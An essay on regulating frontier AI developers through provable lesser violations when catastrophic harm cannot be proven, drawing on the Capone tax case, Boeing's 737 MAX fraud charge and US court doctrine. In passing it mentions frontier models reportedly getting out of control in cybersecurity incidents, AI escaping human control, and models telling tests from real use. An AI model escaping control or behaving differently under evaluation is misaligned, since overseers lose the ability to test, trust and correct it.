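# Regulating risky AI through peripheral violations when core harms cannot be proven

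## What a peripheral violation is, and why catastrophic AI harm is hard to prove

Pretextual enforcement is the use of one law against a person or company mainly because of suspected wrongdoing that the law does not cover. The standard example is the prosecution of Al Capone, who led Chicago's dominant crime syndicate in the 1920s. Officials suspected him of bootlegging, bribery, protection rackets and murder, but he went to prison for tax offences. An AI regulator may similarly believe that a company is creating a catastrophic risk, yet be able to prove only that it broke a consumer, data-protection, export or licensing law. The regulator must then decide whether to act on the lesser breach.

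Federal agents could not easily charge Capone with the crimes that worried them. The killings were not a federal crime, as the FBI's *Solving Scarface* (2005) explains, and a separate agency, the Bureau of Prohibition, dealt with alcohol. Treasury investigators examined his finances instead. *The Taxman Cometh* (Marose, 2011) describes how they found cash receipts from a gambling operation linked to Capone, who had never paid income tax or bought assets in his own name. Four years before the trial, the Supreme Court had ruled that the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination does not excuse a criminal from filing a tax return on illegal earnings.

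Al Capone at first pleaded guilty to tax and prohibition charges, expecting a short sentence, but he withdrew the plea when the judge refused to be bound by any deal. The Seventh Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *Capone v. United States* (1932), lists 23 counts in two indictments. The jury convicted him of three felonies, for wilfully trying to evade tax for 1925, 1926 and 1927, and two misdemeanours, for failing to file returns for 1928 and 1929. It acquitted him on the other 18 counts. In October 1931 the judge sentenced him to 11 years in prison and a $50,000 fine, on top of court costs and, according to the FBI's *Al Capone*, $215,000 in back taxes plus interest. He served about seven and a half years. No court ever convicted him of bootlegging, although the historian John Binder says in WTTW's *Catching Capone* that Capone broke the prohibition laws thousands of times.

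### The basic terms

The core harm is what the regulator is really worried about. In Capone's case, it was violence and organised bootlegging. With AI, it is a catastrophe that an AI system causes or makes possible, such as a novice building a biological weapon with a model's help or a system permanently escaping human control. The companies concerned are mostly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models.

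A peripheral violation is a provable breach of a law that legislators did not write to prevent the core harm. Capone's failure to file tax returns is a good example. The Seventh Circuit said the right at stake in the indictment was the government's right to collect an income tax, and the government would have had that same right if he had earned his money legally.

Richman and Stuntz define a pretextual prosecution as one where prosecutors suspect one crime and charge a separate, lesser one. Their essay *Al Capone's Revenge* examines how such cases harm the public. Pretextual enforcement is broader because it also includes civil suits, fines and refused permits. Enforcement can be pretextual even when officials are open about their motive, such as when an official says that a tax case was brought because of suspected murders.

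Two more terms describe what can go wrong. Selective enforcement means acting against one violator while leaving comparable violators alone. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful and useful conduct for fear of enforcement, as when a developer stops publishing its safety tests because any error in them could lead to a lawsuit.

The Capone comparison makes the AI regulator's case look stronger than it is in one respect. Bootlegging and murder were already crimes, and they had already happened; the government lacked evidence, jurisdiction, or both. A frontier developer that takes a reckless risk may have harmed nobody, and taking the risk may be legal. The regulator would then be acting on a belief about future danger, which is much easier to get wrong than a suspicion that someone has committed a crime.

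### Why a catastrophic risk resists proof

Suppose a state attorney general tries to prove in court that a new model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon.

Almost any injury case begins with something that happened, but the catastrophe has not happened, so there is no victim to call as a witness. The evidence of danger tends to show only that harm cannot be ruled out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices make such weapons. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the scientific panel on AI set up by the UN (2026), said in July 2026 that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Both statements are good reasons for caution, but neither proves that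 the harm will come, and the attorney general carries the burden of proof.

Assessments of the risk of losing control of AI have changed quickly. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems of that time lacked the capabilities to escape everyone's control. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author of a survey of national security leaders, refers to recent cybersecurity incidents in which frontier models got out of control. A regulator could cite such incidents, but a break-in to a computer system is far less serious than a catastrophe, and a court would have to infer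 the larger danger from the smaller one.

That inference needs a probability, and experts disagree about it enough that a defence lawyer could easily find one to testify. A 2023 survey put several versions of the question to 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when one version asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median of 1,321 replies was 5% and the mean 16.2%. When the organisers of an event at Harvard put an adapted version to their own audience, the mean was 50.5%. The organisers attribute much of the gap to who chose to attend, and some to the changed wording and two more years of AI progress. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scholarly association, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. He argues in Scientific American's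 *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them take an existential-risk perspective for granted.

Even an agreed probability of catastrophe would not prove the attorney general's case. If the court accepted a figure of 5%, the catastrophe would still be nineteen times more likely not to happen than to happen, and that figure covers the whole AI field over an unlimited period. If ten models shared the risk equally, each would carry about half a percent. A regulator can reasonably find that intolerable, because with eight billion lives at stake it amounts to an expected loss of 40 million. But that calculation doesn't help a court decide whether the harm will occur, because the size of a harm doesn't make it more likely. The attorney general could try to prove only that the model carries a serious risk, which is more promising but works only where a law forbids carrying that risk.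 It would also reopen the dispute over numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts' forecasts imply a fivefold higher risk of a deadly global catastrophe if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow, so the size of the risk depends partly on a pace of progress that nobody can prove in advance.

Causation is also hard to prove, because other people stand between the developer and the victims of a biological attack: someone who gets round the model's safeguards, someone who obtains the materials, and someone who releases the pathogen. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the difficulty of preventing misuse after release among the field's central problems, along with dangerous capabilities that appear unexpectedly and models that spread beyond their makers' reach. The developer can blame someone else at each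 step, but the law does not have to accept that defence. Operators of nuclear plants remain liable for harm by third parties if they failed to take adequate security measures, and *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues for treating AI companies the same way. However, that argument addresses who should pay after harm has occurred, and it does little to help an official show beforehand that every step will happen.

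The company holds much of the evidence that could settle these points. Kierans and colleagues describe safety practices, test procedures and governance so opaque that outsiders can find it impossible to check a developer's claims. Companies may also run their strongest systems internally for long periods without a regulator seeing them. Access to company records would help, but even complete records could leave the question open. Bengio and colleagues point out that test results from before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

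Last, US federal courts are wary of harm that is neither actual nor imminent. They state this most clearly in rulings on standing, the law that decides who may bring a suit. The town of Colorado City, Arizona, challenged a national monument because officials might restrict the water beneath it. The Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the claim, quoting a Supreme Court rule that fear of future harm is not enough unless the harm is "certainly impending". In June 2026 the same court upheld the dismissal of a suit by young climate activists against orders to expand fossil fuel production, finding the link between the orders and their injuries too speculative (Clark, 2026, *Appeals court rejects youth-led challenge to Trump energy orders*).

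The closest precedent in scale is the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). Walter Wagner sued the US government over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, alleging an injury that the court summarised as "destruction of the earth". He lost on almost every point that would be a problem for the attorney general. The judges called his fear speculative. They also held that the US government had not caused the alleged injury, because a European organisation owned and ran the collider, and that a ruling for Wagner would not change how it operated. The decision is not binding precedent, and the evidence for AI risk is far better than Wagner's, but the size of the alleged harm did not lead the court to relax its requirements.

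Standing doctrine restricts private plaintiffs much more than regulators. An agency enforcing a statute need not show that it was injured itself, and some statutes cover harm that is merely likely, as the unfairness rule in federal consumer law does. But to stop a product launch before trial, a judge will normally want evidence that irreparable harm is likely, and a half-percent chance would not ordinarily be called likely.

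### Standards of proof

How sure the decision-maker has to be depends on the kind of case. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove each element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, the standard Capone's jury applied when it acquitted him on eighteen counts. In most US civil cases, the plaintiff must show only that a claim is more likely true than not, although some claims, often including fraud, require clear and convincing evidence. A US agency holding its own hearing usually applies the more-likely-than-not standard too, but it has an advantage if its decision is later reviewed in court. The court generally upholds the agency's findings of fact if a reasonable person could have reached them on the evidence, even if the judges would have decided otherwise.

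Catastrophic harm is therefore easier to prove in civil or administrative proceedings than in criminal ones, but it is still hard. A 5% chance of catastrophe falls far short of the civil standard. Licensing can change more, because applicants often have to show that their product is safe, so scientific uncertainty counts against them. Anderljung and colleagues included licensing among their options for regulating frontier models, but US developers do not need a licence to train or release a model.

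A peripheral violation avoids this problem because it changes the fact in dispute. To prove that a company lied about a test, a regulator needs the statement, the test record, and a reason to think that customers cared. All of this evidence concerns the past, and most of it is on paper, so the regulator doesn't have to predict anything.

### How closely the violation relates to the harm

Peripheral violations differ in relatedness, meaning how closely their facts are tied to the conduct that creates the core harm. Three hypothetical cases show this range.

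A developer might tell customers that it thoroughly tested whether a model could help with biological weapons and found no cause for concern, when its records show that staff cut the tests short after worrying results. This violation is closely related to the core harm. The documents that prove the lie are also evidence about the danger, and an order to test properly and report honestly would directly address that danger. Even here, the violation is an imperfect proxy for the risk, because the offence is the false statement. A rival that ran no tests and made no claims about them might pose a greater risk without deceiving anyone.

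Another developer trains its model on personal data that it collected unlawfully. The relation is partial because collecting data is a step in building the model, but the violation is not evidence of how dangerous the model is. The same system trained on properly licensed data could have the same capabilities. A remedy may apply to the model itself, but a company that lost its model this way could build another from properly licensed data.

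A third developer powers a data centre with gas turbines and has no air permit for them. The breach has only a remote connection to the model, through the electricity that the turbines supply to the chips training it. It would be the same breach if the data centre stored photographs, and training would continue as before once the company obtained a permit or fitted better filters.

The violation least related to the danger of AI may give a regulator the most leverage. Shutting off the turbines might halt a training run overnight, while the case about the false safety claim could take years and end in a corrected web page. A regulator worried about AI may therefore be most tempted to act on the violation that has the least to do with that worry. For this reason, whether action is justified may depend on the case. Someone whose belief about the danger of AI stays the same could approve of action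 over the safety claim, hesitate over the training data and reject action over the turbines.

### Pretext and ordinary enforcement

Plenty of enforcement reduces AI risk without being pretextual. If an air regulator shuts down the turbines because people nearby are breathing the exhaust, and a training run stops as a result, the regulator has still enforced air law for the sake of clean air. Enforcement passes the test for pretext if the official would have brought the case without any concern about the core harm. A regulator that had tolerated identical turbines at a dozen warehouses and acted only when a frontier developer started using them would probably fail.

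In that example the enforcement is both selective and pretextual, but it can be one without the other. An agency with three inspectors enforces selectively even if it has no ulterior motive, because it can't pursue most violators. Enforcement is pretextual but not selective when an agency prosecutes every unpermitted turbine in the state because it fears AI.

A case is also not pretextual when the law was written to address the danger. Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to legally require developers to follow risk-management practices. A company that skips a safety report required by such a law may have harmed nobody, but its breach is not peripheral, because legislators created the duty to prevent the core harm.

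Motives in real cases are usually mixed. A consumer-protection lawyer may want to sue over a false safety claim both because it cheated customers and because the model frightens her. The word "mainly" in the definition does not sort such cases very precisely. If she would have sued over the cheating alone, the enforcement is ordinary, and her fear just gives her another reason to welcome it.

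## Theories of pretextual enforcement: deterrence, signals and accountability

Debate about pretextual prosecution usually concerns fairness to the defendant. He complains that the government singled him out, and the government answers that it could prosecute anyone for the same offence. American courts nearly always side with the government. Most scholars had tolerated the practice with little comment when Harry Litman defended it in *Pretextual Prosecution* (2004). A year later, in *Al Capone's Revenge*, Daniel Richman and William Stuntz turned to its effects on the public. They thought the practice mostly fair to defendants, but argued that it deprives the public of information and probably weakens the deterrence of serious crime.

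### The case for charging the lesser offence

Some offences, such as tax evasion, perjury and lying to investigators, are too harmful to ignore but too common for prosecutors to pursue every time. If prosecutors chose whom to investigate at random, they would waste most of their investigations on people who had done nothing wrong. Charging the violations that investigators find while looking into something worse takes less effort. Richman and Stuntz, who set out this defence before criticising the practice, compare such cases to places that a Michelin guide calls worth a detour but not a trip.

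Prosecuting people for minor offences because they are suspected of serious ones reduces the risk of punishing someone who has done nothing wrong. Al Capone might conceivably have been innocent of tax evasion, but he was much less likely to be innocent of both that and all the other crimes investigators suspected him of. The argument is weaker for an AI developer, who may have committed only the minor offence.

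Fame can be a good reason for choosing a defendant. If officials can bring only a few tax prosecutions, they will deter more people by picking defendants whose trials many people will follow. But prosecutors who overreach may lose public support. Kenneth Starr began by investigating possible fraud around a property venture involving Bill Clinton and ended up pursuing the president's lies about an affair. The Senate acquitted Clinton, and about two-thirds of Americans told pollsters they had a negative opinion of Starr.

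Litman and Jamie Gorelick, then both senior Justice Department officials, had already argued for trusting prosecutors in a 1995 article. According to Richman and Stuntz, they wanted Congress to pass criminal laws that it expected prosecutors to use in only a small share of cases, and to rely mainly on prosecutors' own discretion to limit that use.

All of this assumes that the lesser law is worth enforcing for its own sake. *When Pretexts Make Sense* (Dorf on Law, 2009) defends some pretextual government action as necessary, but condemns it when the target is fairly insignificant conduct, such as steroid use, that arguably should not be a crime. By that standard, a licensing rule is a poor basis for a case against an AI developer if officials would be embarrassed to enforce it against anyone else.

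### Jackson's warning

In *The Federal Prosecutor*, a well-known warning about prosecutors' discretion, Attorney General Jackson (1940) told a conference of federal prosecutors that they had to choose their cases, since even ten times the Justice Department's staff could not pursue every probable offence. He said they should choose the cases with the most flagrant offences, the greatest public harm and the most certain proof.

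But a prosecutor who can choose cases can also choose defendants. The law books contain so many crimes, Jackson said, that a prosecutor has a fair chance of finding a technical violation by almost anyone. He saw the greatest danger of abuse in "picking the man and then searching the law books" for a charge. Cases against supposed subversives particularly worried him because prosecutors had definite standards for murder and larceny but none for subversion.

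Reckless AI development has no settled definition, unlike the crimes officials suspected Capone of committing, so two honest officials could draw up quite different lists of the companies engaged in it. A large developer also has to comply with privacy, employment, export, securities and environmental law, so an official who searches for long enough will probably find a breach.

Jackson thought the prosecutor's own sense of fair play was perhaps the best protection, and some prosecutors still agree. The Jackson List's *The Federal Prosecutor in 1940 and in Hope Even Today* (2026) recommends an essay by Scotten, a former federal prosecutor, who thinks Jackson's speech does more than the department's rules to make lawyers act rightly, if they follow it.

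Hylton and Khanna (2004) argue in *A Public Choice Theory of Criminal Procedure* that the high standard of proof in criminal trials serves mainly to limit abuse of the power to punish. When officials can easily enforce the law selectively, people lobby them, and the officials come under pressure to give up deterrence for other goals. A peripheral charge weakens this protection without breaking any rule, because prosecutors who prove a tax offence beyond reasonable doubt don't have to prove a murder they also suspect. Likewise, an AI company could urge a privacy regulator to investigate a rival it describes as dangerous, and the regulator could win its case without anyone testing whether the rival is dangerous.

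### How a lesser charge muddies the message

Richman and Stuntz argue that Capone's conviction for tax evasion taught other gangsters to avoid publicity and make some show of paying tax, but not that they would go to prison for running illegal breweries and bribing the police. Anthony Accardo, who inherited much of Capone's organisation but was far less famous, never spent a night in jail and died at 86.

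Pretextual prosecution also deprives voters and legislators of information. If prosecutors convict a murderer only of lying on a loan application, the public doesn't learn that a killing took place, how it happened or that the police solved it, and legislators can't tell whether the agency they oversee is doing its job. The individual prosecutor has little reason to care, because she gets credit for the conviction now, while the harm falls later on her office, other agencies and the voters.

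Pretextual charges do little harm when the public can learn about the suspected crimes elsewhere. Newspapers had widely reported what Capone did. In the 1960s Robert Kennedy's Justice Department prosecuted a former Capone gunman for having 563 game birds in his freezer, 539 over the limit. Richman and Stuntz think such cases may have done the public no harm, since reporters already knew who belonged to the Mafia and the police counted its murders.

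After the attacks of September 2001, the US Justice Department cited Robert Kennedy's example and prosecuted terrorism suspects for offences such as document fraud. It classified 288 convictions in fiscal year 2002 as related to terrorism. Congress's auditors found that it had misclassified at least 132 of them and doubted the accuracy of the rest. When a research group at Syracuse University later questioned the department's record, a spokesman replied that early prosecutions on minor charges disrupted plots, and cited Al Capone as the precedent. He may have been right, but outsiders could not check, because the department had never proved that the people it convicted were terrorists.

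Richman and Stuntz still concluded that the department might have no realistic alternative to lesser charges in terrorism cases, because a plotter may do almost nothing provably illegal until the attack. The AI regulator is in a similar position, since the harm lies in the future and the public has no independent measure of how much danger the regulator has removed. Officials may therefore find lesser charges most useful in the cases where the public can learn least from them.

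A hypothetical example shows how much information a lesser charge can provide about whether a developer is dangerous. Suppose that 20 of 100 AI developers are dangerous. Privacy regulators, guided partly by their suspicions, fine 60% of the dangerous developers (12) and 20% of the others (16). Of the 28 fined developers, 12 are dangerous, or 43%, compared with 20% of all developers.

A customer who hears of a fine has reason to be more suspicious, because the chance that the company is dangerous rises from 20% to 43%, but the company is still more likely to be safe. The lack of a fine is only somewhat reassuring, since 8 of the other 72 companies (about 11%) are dangerous. A legislator who counted every fine as a success against dangerous AI would count 28 successes instead of 12. Penalties for an offence that required proof of danger would be more informative. If regulators penalised the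 same 12 dangerous companies and only 2% of the safe ones, about 88% of the penalised companies would be dangerous.

The customer can work out the 43% only if she knows how often regulators fine safe and dangerous developers. If they fined both at the same rate, a fine would leave her estimate at 20%. An official could at least make his motive public by announcing that he brought the privacy case because the company was dangerous. But he would then be asking people to trust his judgement about something he had not proved, as the Justice Department did with its terrorism figures.

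### Why federal prosecutors do it more than local ones

Local prosecutors in the United States rarely use the strategy that convicted Al Capone, although state law gives them plenty of minor offences to charge. Richman and Stuntz think this is mainly because voters can hold prosecutors to account. Almost everywhere, voters elect the chief local prosecutor, and they expect action on murder, rape and robbery. They know roughly what these crimes are, and the FBI publishes counts of them. If a county has three times as many murders as murder prosecutions, the prosecutor's opponent at the next election will point this out. Serious cases also take up nearly all of the office's time.

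Local prosecutors tend to charge murder as murder and accept a greater risk of losing. Around the year 2000, guilty pleas accounted for 95% of felony convictions in state courts, but only 58% of convictions for murder and non-negligent manslaughter. Prosecutors who cared only about winning could have offered more of those defendants an easy plea to a different charge.

Federal prosecutors have wide powers and fewer cases that they must bring than state and local prosecutors. When Richman and Stuntz wrote, the country had more than 700,000 state and local police officers and only about 11,000 FBI agents, so nobody expected the FBI to deal with most crime. Nobody could count all mail frauds. Congress had also created offences that let prosecutors avoid having to prove the hardest points. For example, they could charge a corrupt local official with depriving citizens of his honest services without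 proving that he had taken money in return for a favour. The Supreme Court narrowed that offence in 2010.

A regulator worried about AI is much more like the federal prosecutor. A consumer-protection agency enforces a broad law with a small staff, and no published figure shows how many catastrophes it has averted. Voters elect most state attorneys general but have no equivalent of the murder rate for judging their work on AI. If Richman and Stuntz are right about incentives, these officials will often be tempted to bring peripheral cases whether or not the cases make AI safer.

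The remedies in *Al Capone's Revenge* are mostly ways of changing those incentives. Richman and Stuntz wanted narrower crimes that match the conduct prosecutors mean to punish, and clearer responsibility for particular problems. They also praised a New York police practice they called Capone in reverse. Officers arrested people for jumping subway turnstiles and found that about one in seven was already wanted for another offence, for which prosecutors could then convict them. An AI regulator could similarly use a minor breach to obtain records and then bring a case over the conduct they reveal. That would make clear which conduct is being punished, but it works only if the more serious conduct is also illegal.

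### What a penalty gives a developer reason to do

The effect on deterrence is easier to see from the company's side. Suppose a developer has broken a paperwork rule and its model also carries a core risk. Reducing the core risk would cost $40m, and fixing the paperwork would cost $5m. An audit always finds the paperwork breach, which carries a $100m penalty. The regulator audits 60% of companies that look risky and 10% of those that don't. Reducing the core risk would make the developer look safe, which would cut its expected penalty for the breach from $60m to $10m.

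| What the developer does | Spending | Expected penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $60m | $60m |
| Reduces the core risk only | $40m | $10m | $50m |
| Cures the paperwork only | $5m | $0 | $5m |
| Does both | $45m | $0 | $45m |

The developer can remove its whole exposure for $5m by fixing its paperwork, which leaves it no financial reason to reduce the core risk. The threat appears to work if the regulator considers only the first two rows, where looking safe costs the developer $40m and saves it $50m in expected penalties. Even if the regulator raised the penalty to $1bn, the developer would still spend $5m on the paperwork and nothing on safety. Reducing the core risk would become the cheapest choice only if fixing the paperwork cost more than $50m.

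Pretextual enforcement deters core risk only where the breach is hard to fix or where fixing it means changing the risky conduct. A company that has trained a model on unlawfully collected data may be able to fix the breach only by retraining the model. It then has a reason to look safe, if the regulator is in fact more lenient with safer companies. The operator of unpermitted gas turbines, by contrast, can fit filters and otherwise continue as before.

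Even when a violation is closely connected to the danger, enforcement may not reduce that danger. A developer that has falsely claimed to test its model thoroughly could respond by running the tests or by deleting the claim. Deleting it has little downside unless customers or another law require some statement about testing.

The example also optimistically assumes that a company has to be safer to look safer. If it can get the same reduction in audits by keeping its worrying test results quiet, it will prefer to do that. Other gangsters could similarly have learned from Capone's trial to hide evidence better rather than commit fewer crimes.

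Concentrating on suspected companies may also weaken the paperwork rule. In the example, a company that looks safe still faces an expected penalty of $10m, so it pays the $5m to comply. If the regulator moved its auditors to the risky-looking companies and the audit rate for the rest fell below 5%, the safe-looking companies would save money by ignoring the rule. Richman and Stuntz describe this happening in tax enforcement, where investigators concentrated on the untaxed income of mobsters and drug dealers, and ordinary tax cheats knew they had little to fear.

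Sanctions other than fines also matter. Capone's sentence kept him out of business for years, whatever other gangsters learned from it, and an order that stopped a training run could similarly reduce risk without deterring anyone. The example of a fine shows only what a company has reason to do. How companies respond in practice has to be judged from measured evidence.

### When legislators choose the substitute

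In pretextual enforcement, an official decides whom to pursue and then picks an offence that is easy to prove. Legislators sometimes create such an offence in advance. In *Proxy Crimes*, Bystranowski and Mungan (2022) use the title term for offences that punish conduct that is barely wrongful, if at all, because it tends to accompany a wrong that is hard to prove or deter. The standard example is possessing burglary tools. Jeremy Bentham had already noted that English law once made it a serious crime to remove the marks from shipwrecked goods, since anyone who did so probably meant to steal them.

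Some proxy crimes come before the real wrong, such as possessing burglary tools, and others come after it, such as moving large amounts of cash. A third kind omits the element that is hardest to prove, so an official can be guilty of accepting an illegal gratuity without proof of the bargain that would make it a bribe. Only the first kind lets police intervene before the harm occurs, which makes it the most relevant model for a catastrophe, after which punishment would be of little use.

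A proxy crime avoids some of Jackson's worry, because the legislature announces it beforehand and applies it to everyone. But the state can still convict people who never intended the real wrong, and the conviction doesn't make clear what they are being punished for. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on what punishment is for. Bystranowski (2017), in *Retributivism, Consequentialism, and the Risk of Punishing the Innocent*, argues that people who justify punishment by desert have strong reason to keep the standard of proof high, while those who justify it by results may want to relax it in some cases.

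Bystranowski and Mungan take the second approach and weigh the harm prevented against the innocent conduct that people give up. The balance can depend on how often the prohibited conduct is innocent. They discuss *Benton v. United States* (1956), in which police had found a sledgehammer, an axe, two wrecking bars and a knotted rope in a man's car. A statute made it a crime to possess tools that could reasonably be used in a crime unless the owner could satisfactorily account for them. Judge Bazelon reversed the conviction because such tools have many legitimate uses. He thought a presumption of guilt might be acceptable for something like opium, which people generally hold for illicit purposes.

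By the same standard, a missing air permit is poor evidence that an AI developer is dangerous. Falsifying the results of a biological-weapons test is stronger evidence, because few honest companies would have a reason to do it.

To protect innocent people, Bystranowski and Mungan would let defendants avoid conviction by showing that they did not act to bring about the harm. The legislature could decide how strong their evidence must be. An AI version of this defence might spare a developer the penalty for a minor breach if the developer proved that its model was safe. This would put the burden of proof on the company that holds the records, but the science may be too uncertain for even a careful company to meet it. The defence also would not give the developer in the deterrence example a financial reason to invest in safety, because spending $5m on paperwork would still be cheaper than spending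 $40m on safety.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US government charged Boeing with a lesser offense that was closely tied to the danger. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It alleged that two of Boeing's technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about when the MCAS flight software could operate. The FAA had then left the software out of its report on pilot training. The department did not accuse Boeing of killing anyone or of designing an unsafe aircraft. Lying to a safety regulator is serious in itself, so people can reasonably disagree about whether the case was pretextual.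 But the charge was narrower than the wrong that made the public want a prosecution, and prosecutors could prove much of it from internal messages.

The Justice Department settled the case without a trial, promising to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay a little over $2.5bn: $1.77bn for airlines, $500m for the families of the dead, and a criminal penalty of $243.6m, about a tenth of the total.

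The fraud charge against Boeing was a better deterrent than most peripheral charges. A manufacturer that wants to avoid such a charge has to tell the FAA the truth about its software, and the FAA can then demand more training or examine the design more closely. Correcting the violation therefore helps reduce the danger. But the charge covers only what a company tells its regulator and gives it no new reason to build the aircraft well. In January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Justice Department was due to end, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. In May the department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper programme for preventing and detecting fraud.

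The message to the public was mixed. The agreement attributed the deception to two employees and stated that senior management had not facilitated it. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Accident investigators and a congressional inquiry revealed more than the prosecution did about why Boeing had let MCAS rely on a single sensor. Those investigations took place because the aircraft had crashed, and if a regulator acted before an AI catastrophe, there would be no accident to investigate.

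The families objected that the department had negotiated the agreement without them, although federal law gives crime victims a right to confer with prosecutors. The department replied that the crime was a fraud on the FAA, so the families were not its victims. It could make that argument only because it had charged the lesser offence. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the argument in October 2022, finding that the 346 people would not have died without the fraud. He later ruled, however, that he could not undo the agreement.

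After the Alaska Airlines accident, Boeing agreed to plead guilty. The families called the terms far too lenient and asked for a trial. Judge O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024, mainly because of how the independent monitor would be chosen. The Justice Department then agreed not to prosecute in return for a $1.1bn package, including another $444.5m for the families. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, so it ended without a conviction for either the fraud or the deaths. He wrote that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe, but that he had no authority to reject it on that ground.

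## How courts treat a lawful charge brought for another reason

Suppose a privacy agency proves that an AI developer trained a new model on its customers' medical messages after promising not to, and the developer does not deny it. During the case, the developer obtains an internal email in which the agency's head of enforcement wrote that the case was meant to stop the training run, because she thought the model would be dangerous. The agency has no legal power over dangerous models, so the developer asks a court to dismiss the case.

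In the United States, the developer's challenge would probably fail. Courts there rarely reject a provable charge because of a hidden motive, and they are less troubled by fear of a dangerous model than by some other motives. The developer would have a better chance if the agency lied about its reasons or wanted to punish the company for something it had said. The email could hurt the agency's case more in Europe, especially in Britain.

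### Police stops and demands for documents

The American case that most favours the agency is *Whren v. United States* (1996). Plainclothes drug officers in Washington watched a truck wait at a stop sign for more than 20 seconds, turn without signalling and speed away. They stopped it and saw crack cocaine in a passenger's hands. Local police rules discouraged plainclothes officers from making routine traffic stops, and the defendants argued that the traffic offence was only an excuse to look for drugs. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the officers' motive made no difference. The officers had good grounds to believe the driver had broken traffic law, so the stop was reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures.

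*Whren* helps the privacy agency only by analogy, because a lawsuit over a broken promise is neither a search nor a seizure. The Court also allowed that motive may matter when officials can inspect a business without first having grounds to suspect it. The purpose of such an inspection justifies it, so an official who uses a routine inspection to look for something else may lose that justification.

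Regulators rely on powers that don't require probable cause far more than traffic police do. One example is the civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents or testimony that an agency issues before any lawsuit. In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the Supreme Court held that the tax authorities need a legitimate purpose when they demand records, and it gave pressuring someone to settle a separate dispute as an example of an improper purpose. *United States v. Clarke* (2014) added that a taxpayer may question officials about their motives after pointing to specific facts that suggest bad faith. Lower courts apply similar rules to other agencies.

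The date of the email therefore matters. If the head of enforcement wrote it before her agency demanded the developer's records, the developer could use it to resist the demand, or at least to question her under oath. Once the agency has obtained the records and proved the breach, the email helps the developer much less.

### Selective prosecution

The Court in *Whren* said that people who believe the police chose them because of race should rely on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The founding case for such claims is *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco required anyone running a laundry in a wooden building to get the consent of the city's board of supervisors. The board refused about 200 Chinese applicants and approved all but one of about 80 non-Chinese applicants. The city jailed Yick Wo for working without consent, and the Supreme Court freed him because officials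 had applied a neutral-looking law "with an evil eye and an unequal hand".

Few defendants have had evidence that clear. David Wayte refused to register for the military draft and told officials so in writing. The government was then prosecuting only people who reported themselves or whom others reported, out of hundreds of thousands who had not registered. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld the policy. A defendant had to show both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. To show purpose, he had to prove that officials chose the policy because it would fall mainly on vocal objectors, not just that they knew it would.

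*United States v. Armstrong* (1996) made evidence of selective prosecution harder to get. Black defendants facing crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles showed that the defendant was black in all 24 such cases the federal defender's office closed in 1991. The Supreme Court refused their request for the prosecutors' files because they had not identified people of other races whom prosecutors could have charged but did not. A defendant thus needs good evidence of discrimination to obtain the documents that would best prove it. Such claims rarely succeed, but their success rate may be a poor measure of how selective enforcement is.

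The AI developer already has its document, the email, but it does not show the kind of discrimination the developer would need to prove. Equal protection law is strictest about distinctions based on traits such as race and religion, or on people's use of constitutional rights. For most other distinctions, officials need only a rational reason. A single company can complain that an agency singled it out irrationally, but a belief that its model is dangerous is a rational reason to investigate it first. The email may therefore help the agency on this point.

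Companies have also had little success complaining that a regulator left their competitors alone. Moog Industries, a maker of car parts, asked the courts to delay a Federal Trade Commission order against its pricing until the commission had dealt with rivals that priced the same way. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), the Supreme Court let the commission decide whether to delay the order, unless it had clearly abused its discretion.

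### When the official reason is made up

US agencies must give reasons for many of their decisions, and in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) the Supreme Court rejected a reason it thought officials had invented. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The evidence suggested that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court, voting five to four, called the explanation contrived and sent the decision back to his department. The census went ahead without the question.

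The ruling is narrow. The Court accepted that Ross had the power to add the question and that the evidence could support his choice. It also said judges may not set aside a decision merely because officials had other, unstated reasons. Ross lost because his stated reason seemed to have played no real part in the decision. The challengers could prove this only because they had obtained evidence from outside the official file, which courts normally allow only after a strong showing of bad faith.

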